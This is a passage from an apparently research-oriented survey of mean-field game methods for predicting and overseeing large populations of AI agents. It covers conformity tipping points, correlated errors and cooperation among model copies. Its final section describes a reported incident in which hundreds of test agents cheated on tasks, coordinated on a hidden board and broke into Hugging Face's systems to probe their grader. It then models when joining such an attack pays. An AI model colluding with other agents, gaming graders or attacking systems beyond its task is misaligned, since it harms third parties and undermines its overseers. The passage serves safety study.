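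De Marzo and colleagues checked such predictions by gradually raising and lowering the number of planted agents. The measured tipping points followed the calculated ones closely on average, though individual cases varied. For some pairs, planting agents as less than 10% of the population was enough to tip it.

### Forecasts from undisturbed behaviour

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) reports a population that recovered. Its 12 agents, all running Llama 3.1 8B, chose between two options, again called A and B here. The agents met in random pairs, and each remembered its last five encounters.

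From 12 runs without planted agents, Magistrali and Shani measured g(d), the average chance that an agent chose B when d of its five remembered partners had done so. If a share φ of the choices that agents encounter are B, and the five memories are independent, the average chance of choosing B is

F = Σ C(5, d) φᵈ (1 − φ)⁵⁻ᵈ g(d), summed over d from 0 to 5,

where C(5, d) is the number of ways to pick d of the five memories. Planted agents that always choose B raise φ. If k of the N agents are planted and the rest choose B at a rate m, then φ = [k + (N − k)m]/N. The forecast is the rate that reproduces itself, F = m.

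| Planted agents among 12 | Forecast rate of choosing B | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

Magistrali and Shani made the forecasts without using any choices from disturbed populations, and fixed them before running these tests. The forecasts are very accurate, but the test was easier than it looks. A constant guess of 0.65 would also have met the success criterion, an error of at most 0.05, even though its average error is about five times that of the forecasts. Some of the accuracy was also luck, because two errors partly cancelled. With two planted agents, inaccuracy in the curve g caused an error of about 0.028, and the assumption of independent memories caused an error of about 0.020 in the opposite direction.

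In populations of up to 48 agents, every forecast was within 0.05 of the measured rate, though the forecasts tended to be too high. With 24 planted agents among 48, for example, the forecast was 0.707 and the measured rate was 0.674. These forecasts were based on watching the agents interact. When Magistrali and Shani instead questioned a single agent about invented histories, their forecast for the undisturbed population was 0.18 too high.

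They also replaced six planted agents with ordinary ones after either 5 or 30 rounds. In both cases the average rate returned to about 0.53, close to the forecast of 0.537, so even 30 rounds of pressure had no lasting effect on the average. Individual runs recovered less fully, with only five of the eight in each group ending within 0.05 of their own earlier level.

### Why one population recovers and another does not

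The slope of the response curve can explain the two studies' apparently conflicting results. After the planted agents leave, the shift they caused shrinks with each round of responses if the slope is below 1. If the slope is 1.2, a shift of 10 percentage points becomes 12, then 14.4, and keeps growing until the curve flattens near a second stable state.

In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, the steepest slope is β, which was often well above 1. For Magistrali and Shani's agents, the slope is at most 0.904, which is five times the largest step between neighbouring values of g. Because this bound is below 1, the fitted curve can have only one stable state. The evidence is not conclusive, because the bound's 95% interval, 0.78 to 1.02, extends above 1.

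The choice of model accounts for some of the difference. Llama 3.1 8B also conformed less than the larger models in De Marzo and colleagues' study. On the gender question, it always returned to its preferred side, while Gemma could get stuck.

The studies also used different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are: 0.7 for Magistrali and Shani and 0.2 for De Marzo and colleagues. Magistrali and Shani calculate that their bound would rise to 1.03 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.19 at 0.2, which would allow a second stable state but not guarantee one, though they ran no populations at those settings. De Marzo and colleagues found little difference between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5 in their experiment, so temperature is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their agents also saw everyone's opinion, while Magistrali and Shani's remembered five encounters.

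As with payments, an overseer has to keep intervening unless its target is a stable state, and the slope helps to show whether it is. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, the planted agents have to stay, but if it is above 1 and the bias is small enough, a temporary intervention may work.

### Measurements that do not carry over

One forecast failed because the agents' bias changed between questions. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, studied groups of 32 Llama 3.1 8B agents judging whether climate claims were true. After 31,824 queries to single agents, but before running any groups, Fukushima registered a prediction that a wrong consensus would become impossible once agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the 31 messages available to them.

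In 1,414 runs, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point. Even when three quarters of the agents started on the correct side, it won only 28% to 45% of the time.

The agents' response to messages had carried over to the new claims, but their bias, the log-odds of a correct answer before reading any messages, had not. The bias averaged 0.94 for the claims used in the measurements and ranged from only 0.16 to 0.55 for the four claims in the test. With each claim's own bias, the same equations reproduced the groups' final shares with a typical error of 9 percentage points. For three of the four claims, the only stable state in the equations was the wrong answer. Those groups had no tipping point to be pushed past, so a temporary intervention would not have helped.

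The groups also ran for only eight rounds, too few to show a change in the long-run outcome near the predicted threshold. But the short runs can't explain why the original prediction failed when agents read very few messages, because in that case it was far off even for eight rounds.

The bias came from the wording of the claims. When Fukushima negated the four false claims, the groups again moved towards agreeing with the new versions, which were true.

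The method worked much better on a second model, Qwen3 8B, when Fukushima measured each claim separately. In 15 of 16 conditions, it correctly predicted whether the group would end up right, end up wrong, or go either way depending on its starting point. Where there was a tipping point, its predicted position was off by an average of 4 percentage points. These figures come from a later version of the estimation procedure, but the predictions used no group results. An overseer could make the same measurements with single-agent queries, but would have to repeat them for each question, and probably for each way of asking it.

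### How many agents make the outcome predictable

A mean-field forecast also needs a population large enough for chance to average out. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses a naming game to measure how large. Two randomly chosen agents each say one of two words and gain points if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, so its memory has 1,365 possible states, including those with fewer than five encounters at the start. The agents never learn that they belong to a larger group, according to NERDS (2026), the research group of one of the authors, which also announced the paper's publication in *PNAS*.

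Flint and colleagues recorded the probability that the model would say each word, given each possible memory. They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words. After checking that the two methods agreed closely, they simulated large populations from the stored probabilities instead of calling the models every time.

If xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j, the population follows

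dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The first term removes agents whose memory changes, and the second adds agents that arrive at memory k. The equation is a forward step like the one in a mean-field game, but it uses measured behaviour instead of optimal behaviour, so there is no backward step.

The outcome often differed from what single agents preferred. In populations of 24, interaction could strengthen a preference, reverse it, or create one where agents had been neutral. When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents from the four models had almost the same tendencies, but populations of QwQ and Phi settled on "her" and those of GPT-4o and Llama on "his".

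Larger populations were more predictable. For one pair of words with GPT-4o, the favoured word won 63% of runs in the smallest population shown, and 72%, 98% and 100% in successively larger ones. The population size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

Chance matters most in the first few encounters, when a small group can drift far enough from an even split to settle on either word. Trials with a few dozen agents can therefore settle on different words even if a full-sized population would always settle on the same one.

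The rate equation explains both the outcomes that are certain and two exceptions. Large Llama populations did not always agree on a word when the choice was between "less" and "more" or between "old" and "young", and the equation has no clearly stable consensus for either pair. In some other cases, consensus on either word is stable. A population that starts with empty memories then goes to the favoured word, but one pushed far enough towards the other word should stay there.

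De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, derived a simpler condition for a version of the naming game in which the listener accepts or rejects each proposed word. If listeners accept words they already have with probability π and new words with probability φ, a population choosing between two words should move towards agreement when 3π − 2φ − 1 is positive. Meeting this condition does not mean that agreement will be quick. At the lowest temperature, 150 agents running Phi-3 easily met it, with π about 0.75 and φ near zero, but had not agreed after 175,000 encounters.

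### When the average leaves out too much

In all these populations except Fukushima's, any agent could see or meet any other. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities in which each agent had its own contacts and knew which were friendly and which were unfriendly. Most had 32 agents, which exchanged short messages for eight rounds about either a maths problem with two possible answers or a political statement. Each agent had its own expertise or personality.

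Their best rule gives separate weights to friendly and unfriendly contacts and adds the agent's own leaning. They compared it with three simpler rules. One assumes that no agent changes its opinion, another uses only the agent's own leaning, and the third, a mean-field rule, combines that leaning with a pull towards the whole group's average opinion. The score gives equal weight to agents that switch opinions and agents that don't, so always predicting "no change" one round ahead scores 50%.

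The network rule scored 75% to 86% when predicting the next round on unfamiliar networks of the same kind, compared with 54% to 73% for the mean-field rule. Predicting all eight rounds from the starting opinions was harder:

| Model | Politics: no change | Politics: mean field | Politics: network | Maths: no change | Maths: mean field | Maths: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.0% | 57.2% | 77.2% | 55.0% | 55.5% | 65.9% |
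| Gemma 3n E4B | 59.3% | 65.8% | 66.8% | 62.2% | 68.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 65.1% | 65.5% | 69.2% | 53.2% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 56.8% | 60.5% | 60.8% |

For politics with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, forecasts based on the average were worse than assuming no change. This weakness of the mean-field rule is unsurprising, because an agent that distrusts some of its contacts isn't responding to an average, which breaks one of the method's assumptions. For maths, including the network barely improved the eight-round forecasts with Gemma and Llama.

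These scores all concern individual agents, but an overseer may care more about how often groups end in agreement, in a split or with a new majority. The network rule reproduced the shares of these outcomes with an average error of about 3 percentage points for maths and 5 for politics. It could not reliably predict how a particular group would end. Rerunning the group was not a reliable guide either, because groups with the same members, question and network often ended differently. The network rule also outperformed the simpler rules in a group of 64 agents that mixed two newer models, GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

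Discussion made the groups more accurate at maths, while three of the four models drifted to the right on political statements. El and colleagues attribute the gain in maths to agents with the correct answer having more influence on others. Fukushima reanalysed their data and found that, in all four models, messages from the correct side had about the same influence as messages from the wrong side. Fukushima attributes the gain to the agents' own leanings instead. If so, discussion will not reliably help when those leanings are wrong, as happened with the false climate claims.

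### Predicting who takes part

On an open platform, the overseer also has to predict which agents will be active. Research on simulating human users shows how much this matters. *MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models to simulate how people on the Chinese social network Weibo react to news. One writes a running summary of the population's reactions, which serves as the mean field. The other reads this summary and a user's profile and writes that user's next post. The KL divergence between the simulated and real reactions, a measure of how much their distributions differ, was 47% lower than for methods without a mean field.

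Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems*, point out that MF-LLM received the real sequence of users who would post next, which a forecaster wouldn't have. The paper's contact details include MF-LLM's first author, so the criticism is not fully independent. Their own system, OpenSim, predicts how many people will post and who they will be. When it chose participants from a pool specific to each event, its KL divergence was on average 35% lower than MF-LLM's across five versions of the Qwen model. When it chose from an outside pool, it did 66% worse than MF-LLM on one version of Qwen and 7% worse on another.

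This evidence is about simulated people, so it doesn't show that AI agents follow a mean-field law. But the same difficulty would arise with AI agents that join and leave a platform. A response curve measured on one set of agents may be of little use if a different set is active later.

### Simple choices and small models

In nearly all the experiments, AI agents chose between two options, and nearly all the populations were copies of one model. The models were mostly small or old, except in El and colleagues' mixed group. De Marzo and colleagues turned off or minimised step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, but agents doing real work often rely on it.

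It isn't clear how newer models would differ. Larger models in De Marzo and colleagues' study tended to conform more, which makes it easier for a population to get stuck. But Fukushima did not detect the small Llama model's tendency to agree with claims when testing a 70-billion-parameter version, though these tests used only single agents.

If the method works for newer models, it will help attackers as well as overseers, because anyone who can query a model can estimate its conformity and bias. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, an overseer would learn that two or three planted agents can restore a population of 50, and an attacker would learn that 20 can tip it. The attacker may need fewer than 20, because agents respond to the opinions they see, and De Marzo and colleagues note that a minority can look larger by posting more. A platform could counter this by showing each account's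 opinion only once, but an attacker could then open more accounts.

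## Unlike agents, influential agents and correlated copies

Agents in a real marketplace, unlike those in most of these experiments, run on different models, deal with different partners and work for owners of very different sizes. Thousands of them may also be copies that make the same mistake at the same time. Each of these features violates an assumption behind mean-field forecasts, and each has a different fix.

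### Agents of different types

Suppose each of 10,000 agents gains something by taking an action that the overseer wants to prevent. Half of them (type 1) gain 0.02 a round and the other half (type 2) gain 0.10, so the average gain is 0.06. If the overseer bases its payment on this average and offers slightly more than 0.06 to every agent that refrains, all the type 1 agents accept, at a total cost of about 300 a round when about 100 would have been enough. The type 2 agents refuse because they gain more by taking the action.

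The standard fix is to give each type its own distribution. In the version Laurière describes, each type makes up a known share of the population and has its own costs and dynamics, which may depend on the distributions of all the types. In equilibrium, each type's rule is its best response to all the distributions, and together the rules produce those same distributions. This needs no new mathematics for an infinite population, because one can treat the type as a fixed part of each agent's state. In a finite population, though, a type with 100 members is no easier to predict than a whole population of 100.

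An overseer that can tell the types apart can pay 0.02 to type 1 and 0.10 to type 2, which costs 600 a round. Otherwise it must offer everyone the same amount, and the best amount depends on the type shares. With equal shares, raising the payment from 0.02 to 0.10 increases the cost from 100 to 1,000 and gets another 5,000 agents to accept. If only 5% of the agents were type 2, the same increase would raise the cost from 190 to 1,000 and get only 500 more to accept. The overseer can estimate the shares by trying several payments and counting how many agents accept each one.

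### Who deals with whom

Agents may also differ in whom they deal with. Graphon games replace the assumption that everyone meets everyone with a connection pattern. In a finite population, a weight w(i, j) describes how strongly agents i and j affect each other. For the infinite version, each agent gets a label u between 0 and 1, and a function W(u, v), called a graphon, replaces the table of weights. If m_v is the distribution of states for an agent with label v, agent u responds to

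∫ W(u, v) m_v dv.

If W is the same for every pair, this is an ordinary mean-field game. If W is constant within blocks of labels, the game has a finite number of types.

Connection patterns can make the population total misleading. Suppose agents in two equally large communities choose between formats A and B, giving a weight of 0.8 to their own community's choices and 0.2 to the other's. If 90% of the first community and 10% of the second use A, the overseer sees an even split. But agents in the first community respond as if 74% of the population used A, and those in the second as if 26% did. If agents imitate each other, both communities may be firmly settled, and an incentive designed for an undecided population may change neither.

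Graphon games require a fairly dense network, in which each agent stays connected to a substantial share of the population as it grows. An agent that deals with 10% of a population of 10,000 has 1,000 partners. If they choose independently between two equally likely options, the share choosing either one typically varies by only 1.6 percentage points. If the agent has ten partners, the share varies by 16 points, however large the population is. The agent's behaviour then depends on which partners it has, so the graphon average predicts it poorly. The network need not be complete, though. François Delarue studied a game on a random network in which every pair has the same chance of a connection, and found that it converges to an ordinary mean-field game.

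Researchers have begun to extend the method to sparser networks. Whether the network is dense or sparse, the overseer needs to know roughly how much each group of agents interacts with every other group, for example from transaction records. It may also need to know which contacts agents distrust, but the standard graphon can't represent distrust because its values lie between 0 and 1.

### Agents too large to ignore

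Suppose one customer accounts for a fifth of a service's maximum load and tosses a coin each day to decide whether to use it. The rest comes from 10,000 small agents, who each do the same. The small agents' decisions typically move the total load from its average by 0.4% of the maximum, while the large customer's decision moves it by 10%. Adding more small agents reduces the 0.4% but not the 10%, as long as the large customer keeps its share.

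In a major-minor game, the major player's state directly affects the costs and movements of every small agent. Random changes in that state therefore act as a common shock, and even an infinite population is predictable only given the major player's history. The major player can't take the population distribution as given when it optimises, because its own choice changes that distribution. To solve the game, the overseer must know the major player's objective and track its state. Such games are much harder to solve than ordinary mean-field games, and Laurière knew of no numerical method for the general continuous version.

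Laurière distinguishes a Nash equilibrium between the major player and the small agents from a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the major player moves first, as an overseer does when it announces a payment rule. Like Elie and colleagues' contracts, this definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the population will settle on the outcome that is best for the leader, but a cautious overseer would plan for the worst possible outcome.

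A firm that runs a large fleet of agents can also be influential, even if each agent is tiny. Mean-field type games describe this situation: the agents within each group cooperate, while the groups compete with each other. Suppose two firms each run half the agents in the earlier example, where the fast service has a delay equal to its share of users and the slow one always has a delay of 1. If the firms send shares x₁ and x₂ of the whole population to the fast service, the first firm minimises

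x₁(x₁ + x₂) + (1/2 − x₁).

The first firm's best choice satisfies 2x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the second firm's satisfies x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, so each sends a third of the population there. The average delay is 7/9, compared with 1 for separate selfish agents and 3/4 for a planner. The firms do better than separate agents because each takes into account the delay its agents cause one another.

The charge of 1/2 that was right for separate agents is now too high. It would reduce the fast service's share from two thirds to one third and leave the average delay at 7/9. The right charge is 1/4, because it should cover only the delay that one firm's agents cause the other firm's agents. To set it, the overseer has to know which agents have the same owner.

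### Copies that err together

Agents that run the same model can make the same mistake without any contact. Suppose the actions of N agents each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(1/N²)[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

The first term in the square brackets adds up the agents' individual variances, and the second adds up the covariances between them. If ρ = 0, the standard deviation is σ/√N. If ρ is positive, the standard deviation never falls below √ρ · σ. With ρ = 0.2 and N = 10,000, it is about 0.45σ instead of 0.01σ, so the average is no more predictable than that of five independent agents. If each of these agents uses a service on half of all days, the daily total typically varies by about 2,240 instead of 50. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the same formula to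 explain why adding correlated agents doesn't make a majority vote reliable.

Language models do make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. This figure is not ρ, but the paper also reports a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of models from different companies when they rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. That may be an overestimate, because both models' errors were measured against the same human rating, so any mistake in the rating counts against both. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

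Other papers have measured how strongly models' errors correlate across test questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) drew repeated answers from 13 small open models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models as judges of whether one sentence follows from another. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine providers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared pairs of open models, reading each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. The last column of the table is 1/ρ, the number of independent agents that an unlimited group with correlation ρ would be worth.

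| Source | Models compared | Correlation ρ | Worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Copies of one model | 0.78 on average (0.53 to 0.97) | 1.3 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Five models from different developers | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Chen | 15 models, mixed questions | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Chen | 15 models, harder questions | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | Nine judges from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.6 |
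| Gorbett and colleagues | Pairs from the same family | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Pairs from different families | 0.26 | 3.8 |

These correlations concern right and wrong answers to identical questions. Deployed agents have different tasks and instructions, which probably makes their actions less alike. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, comes closer to measuring actions. It reports that models tended to agree even though they were asked separately and could not communicate. An overseer would have to measure ρ for the action it cares about.

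Pairwise correlation also doesn't determine how often all the agents fail together. When Chen gave 67 models 330 competition maths problems, all 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%. Although 17 is a small count, the gap suggests that an overseer preparing for the worst days should not rely on ρ alone.

### Forecasts that depend on the shock

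Copies may still be predictable to someone who knows what they are responding to. As Fortuna and Bertalanič point out, separate samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed. Their correlation arises because some questions are harder than others. If pₖ is the chance of a correct answer to question k and p̄ is its average over all questions, then

ρ = Var(pₖ) / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

The same reasoning applies to actions. Suppose the day's news gives each of 10,000 copies either a 72% or a 28% chance of using a service, and both kinds of day are equally common. The correlation between any two copies' choices is then about 0.2. Without knowing the news, an overseer can forecast only 5,000 users, give or take about 2,200. If it knows the news, it can forecast either 7,200 or 2,800, give or take 45.

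Mean-field games with common shocks generalise this idea. An agent's state follows

dX = b dt + σ dW + σ₀ dB,

where b is its average movement, W is its own luck and B is the shock that everyone shares. The agent responds to the population distribution given the history of B. In equilibrium, its rule must be the best response to this random distribution and must also reproduce it for every possible course of the shock. The planner's version has the same structure, as Ren, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Continuous-time q-learning for mean-field control with common noise, part-I*. The planner can't fix the distribution's path in advance, so its rule has to respond to the distribution as it changes.

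To use such a model, an overseer must observe the shock or check the distribution often enough to infer it. This is feasible for news or a price change. A flaw shared by copies of an AI model is harder to observe, because nobody may know which input triggers it until thousands of copies have reacted. By then, the overseer can only respond quickly, and it may lack past cases to estimate the effect from.

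A planner may also be able to change how exposed the agents are to the shock, for example by choosing which models they run. Ren and colleagues allow for this in their theory and find that these choices make learning harder, because there is no longer an explicit formula for improving the planner's rule. Each improvement requires solving a fixed-point problem.

### Does mixing models help?

Suppose equal shares of a very large population run m different models. If ρₛ is the correlation between copies of the same model and ρ_d the correlation between different models, the variance of the average is about

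σ²[ρₛ/m + (1 − 1/m)ρ_d].

For the five models from different developers in the table, ρₛ averages 0.78 and ρ_d is 0.54. Using all five instead of one would lower the standard deviation from 0.88σ to 0.77σ. Even an unlimited number of equally different models would lower it only to 0.73σ.

Mixing models helped more with numerical estimates. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged rough estimates from these five models, the error was 26% smaller than a typical model's. Averaging several answers from one model reduced the error by only about 6%.

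A less similar model may also be less accurate. Two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

so a higher error rate can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, the figures were 8.9% and 8.4%, so the different families did slightly worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Choosing models specifically for their differences works somewhat better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups chosen this way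 gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks than groups of similar ability, with a largest reduction of 4.3 per 100 questions.

Mixed populations may also behave differently when agents compete. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly decided whether to try to use a resource that could serve only C of them. The agents ran six small language models that predicted the next level of demand from recent levels, and a program turned each prediction into a probability of trying. In some versions, the agents also learned whether to follow their model's prediction or do the opposite.

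Agents with different models and the ability to learn overloaded the resource more often than a baseline of identical coin-flipping agents when it could serve fewer than about half of them, and less often when it could serve more. They almost never overloaded it when capacity was plentiful.

The baseline had a large advantage, though, because each of its seven coin-flippers tried with probability C/7, which made their average demand match the capacity C. If C is 2, they overload the resource 32% of the time, compared with 77% for seven agents that each try half the time. If C is 5, the baseline does worse, at 36% compared with 6%. If C is 1, agents that try half the time cause an overload 94% of the time, close to the 92% that Johnson measured for the most elaborate version. Demand in that version stayed around three or four agents even when the capacity was higher. Much of the result may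 therefore come from agents failing to adjust to the capacity, rather than from their diversity or learning.

The experiment also illustrates why the size of correlated groups matters. In the most elaborate version, the agents could sense one another and usually formed two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. If the members of each group act together but the groups act independently, the variance of demand is proportional to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 if all seven agents act together. When the resource was scarce, these agents caused fewer overloads than agents that learned without forming groups. An overseer worried about sudden surges should therefore pay most attention to the model that runs the most agents.

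"Intelligence" in Johnson's title refers to diversity and learning, since every version used small models. For evidence on more capable models, Johnson cites an experiment by Mori and colleagues with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which larger models did worse in the same kind of game. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), apparently the same study, relates this result to older research in which simple agents shared a resource well if their strategies differed enough. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

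### When a reason moves every copy

The assumption that one agent's choice hardly changes the population distribution may not hold for copies. If 10,000 agents run the same model with the same prompt, an argument that persuades one to leave the fast service will probably persuade most of the others too. Each agent might then ask, as the planner does, which rule would be best if all the copies followed it.

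The standard reply is that a copy's choice doesn't cause the other copies to do anything, and whatever they do, the fast service is never slower than the slow one. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, therefore recommends the fast service. Evidential decision theory also considers what an act is evidence of, and a copy's choice is strong evidence of what the other copies will choose. Copies are better off under both theories if they all follow the planner's rule, but the theories differ on whether this gives a single copy a reason to accept a longer wait.

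*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium that covers both views. When an agent considers changing its strategy, it assumes that each of the others will make the same change with probability b. This is a Nash equilibrium if b = 0, and the agents choose the best common rule if b = 1.

The definition can be applied to the two services. Suppose each agent uses the fast service with probability x, and one considers changing this to y. It expects the fast service's share of users to become by + (1 − b)x, so its expected delay is

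y[by + (1 − b)x] + 1 − y.

In equilibrium, this is lowest at y = x, which gives x = 1/(1 + b). A partial charge produced the same formula earlier, with λ in place of b. For these agents, believing that the others will choose as they do has the same effect as a charge. If an overseer overlooked this and imposed the full charge of 1/2 on perfect copies, only a quarter of them would use the fast service, and the average delay would rise from 0.75 to 0.81.

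In practice, b may be well below 1 even for agents that share a model, because exact copies must also share instructions and the software around the model. The general guarantee for this equilibrium also weakens quickly as the number of agents grows. With n agents, the result can fall short of the best common rule by up to a fraction 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range of payoffs. If b is 0.95 and there are 100 agents, that fraction is 99.4%, so the guarantee is almost worthless, although the equilibrium can do much better in particular games.

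Similar agents can also cooperate without evidential reasoning if their owners choose policies that respond to a credible measure of similarity. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each policy cooperates if its measured difference from the other policy is below its threshold. This difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate and earn 3. An owner that lowers its threshold to 0.9 defects 20% of the time, which raises its average payoff by 0.2. But the change also increases the measured difference, so the other player defects 10% of the time, which lowers the first owner's average payoff by 0.3. The owner therefore has a purely causal reason not to lower its threshold.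 However, policies that started at random and learned only to respond to each other usually ended up defecting, so cooperation required special training beforehand.

Kundu and colleagues tested how nine language models respond to a stated similarity score in a single prisoner's dilemma. With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, but not at all at 100%. Each figure is based on only ten answers, and cooperation was less common in a game with more than two players. An overseer therefore can't assume that agents running the same model will cooperate, and would have to test each model.

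Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated more at high scores even when the prompt described a score based on random coin tosses or dice rolls, which contained no information. Anyone who can supply a false similarity score may therefore be able to change how such agents treat each other.

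## A mean-field model of a real collective failure

The experiments described so far mostly gave AI agents simple and harmless choices. In July 2026, hundreds of agents together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks and had deliberately switched off certain safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they began exchanging messages on an improvised board before the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their test tasks. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

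OpenAI then let three outside researchers, from the AI evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not solve in the intended way. They soon learned to produce correct answers by cheating, but they had read a paper about the test and believed that the grader would check how they got their answers. Most of those who joined the attack hoped to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

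Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, models the decision to join the attack as a mean-field game. Graber treats the agents' characteristics as partly unknown and asks under what conditions joining is not an equilibrium, whereas much safety research tries to change what agents want.

### When joining pays

Each agent on the board decides when to join the attack, if ever, and can't take the decision back. This is a stopping problem, like the depositor's choice of when to withdraw in the bank-run model. A passing score is worth 1, and the agent already has a correct answer, so its score depends only on the check. The model uses six quantities. (The hourly chances are strictly continuous rates, but the difference is negligible when they are small.)

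- π is the probability, in the agent's opinion, that the grader checks how it got its answer.
- ψ is the hourly chance that an attacker manages to alter the record of its own work so that it would pass the check.
- η is the perceived hazard, the hourly chance (again in the agent's opinion) that someone catches an attacker and gives it a score of 0.
- a is the hourly chance that one attacker finds a method that would fix everybody's record.
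- M is the largest number of agents on the board at one time.
- ε is the weight an agent gives to the benefit of the others, from 0 for a selfish agent to almost 1.

An agent that stays out expects a score of 1 − π. If it joins and alters its record, its score rises to 1, a gain of π. If someone catches it, it loses the 1 − π it was expecting. A general method would be worth π to each of the M agents, and the agent counts a fraction ε of that. An hour of attacking is therefore worth

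B = π(ψ + εaM) − (1 − π)η.

Suppose a selfish agent faces ψ = 0.0004 and η = 0.001. If it is 80% sure of a check, its expected gain is 0.00032 an hour and its expected loss from the hazard is 0.0002, so it joins. If it is only 50% sure, the expected gain is 0.0002 and the expected loss is 0.0005, so it stays out. Greater confidence that a check is coming raises the expected gain from tampering and lowers the expected loss.

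Setting B to zero gives the belief at which joining starts to pay:

π** = η/(η + ψ + εaM).

In the example, the threshold is 0.71. If the agent also cared about the others, and εaM added another 0.0004, the threshold would fall to 0.56. Agents that want to help their peers are therefore easier to draw into the attack.

The agent has to consider the rest of its run, not just the next hour. If the run ends at time T and nobody else is attacking, the gain from joining at time t is

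∫ e^(−(ψ + η)(s − t)) B(s) ds, from t to T,

where B(s) uses the number of agents on the board at time s. The exponential is the chance that the attacker has neither fixed its record nor got caught by then. If π is at or below π**, B is never positive, so the gain can't be positive either. Other attackers don't change this. They make it more likely that a general method will turn up without the agent's help, which is a reason to wait. Below the threshold, the only equilibrium is that nobody joins.

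### Why the agents' dispositions can stay unknown

An overseer can't calculate π** without numbers that describe the agents, and nobody has measured those numbers. But the formula multiplies belief by the ability to alter the record, so if either is zero, joining brings no gain, whatever the other numbers are.

If π is 0, the agent already expects a full score and can't improve on it. If ψ and a are both 0, an attack brings only the hazard, so any agent that still sees some chance of passing won't attack. In both cases, the overseer doesn't need to know how skilled, cautious or selfish the agents are. Graber admits that the second result is nearly true by definition, because the only reason to attack in the model is to alter the record.

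The guarantee also covers only agents that care about their scores. An agent that wanted Hugging Face's data for some other purpose would attack anyway. The model leaves out moral reasons for staying away. A reader's comment on the forum version of the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes an agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Such refusals seem to have been unusual. Wijk and colleagues found that agents typically realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others.

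### Three levers and their prices

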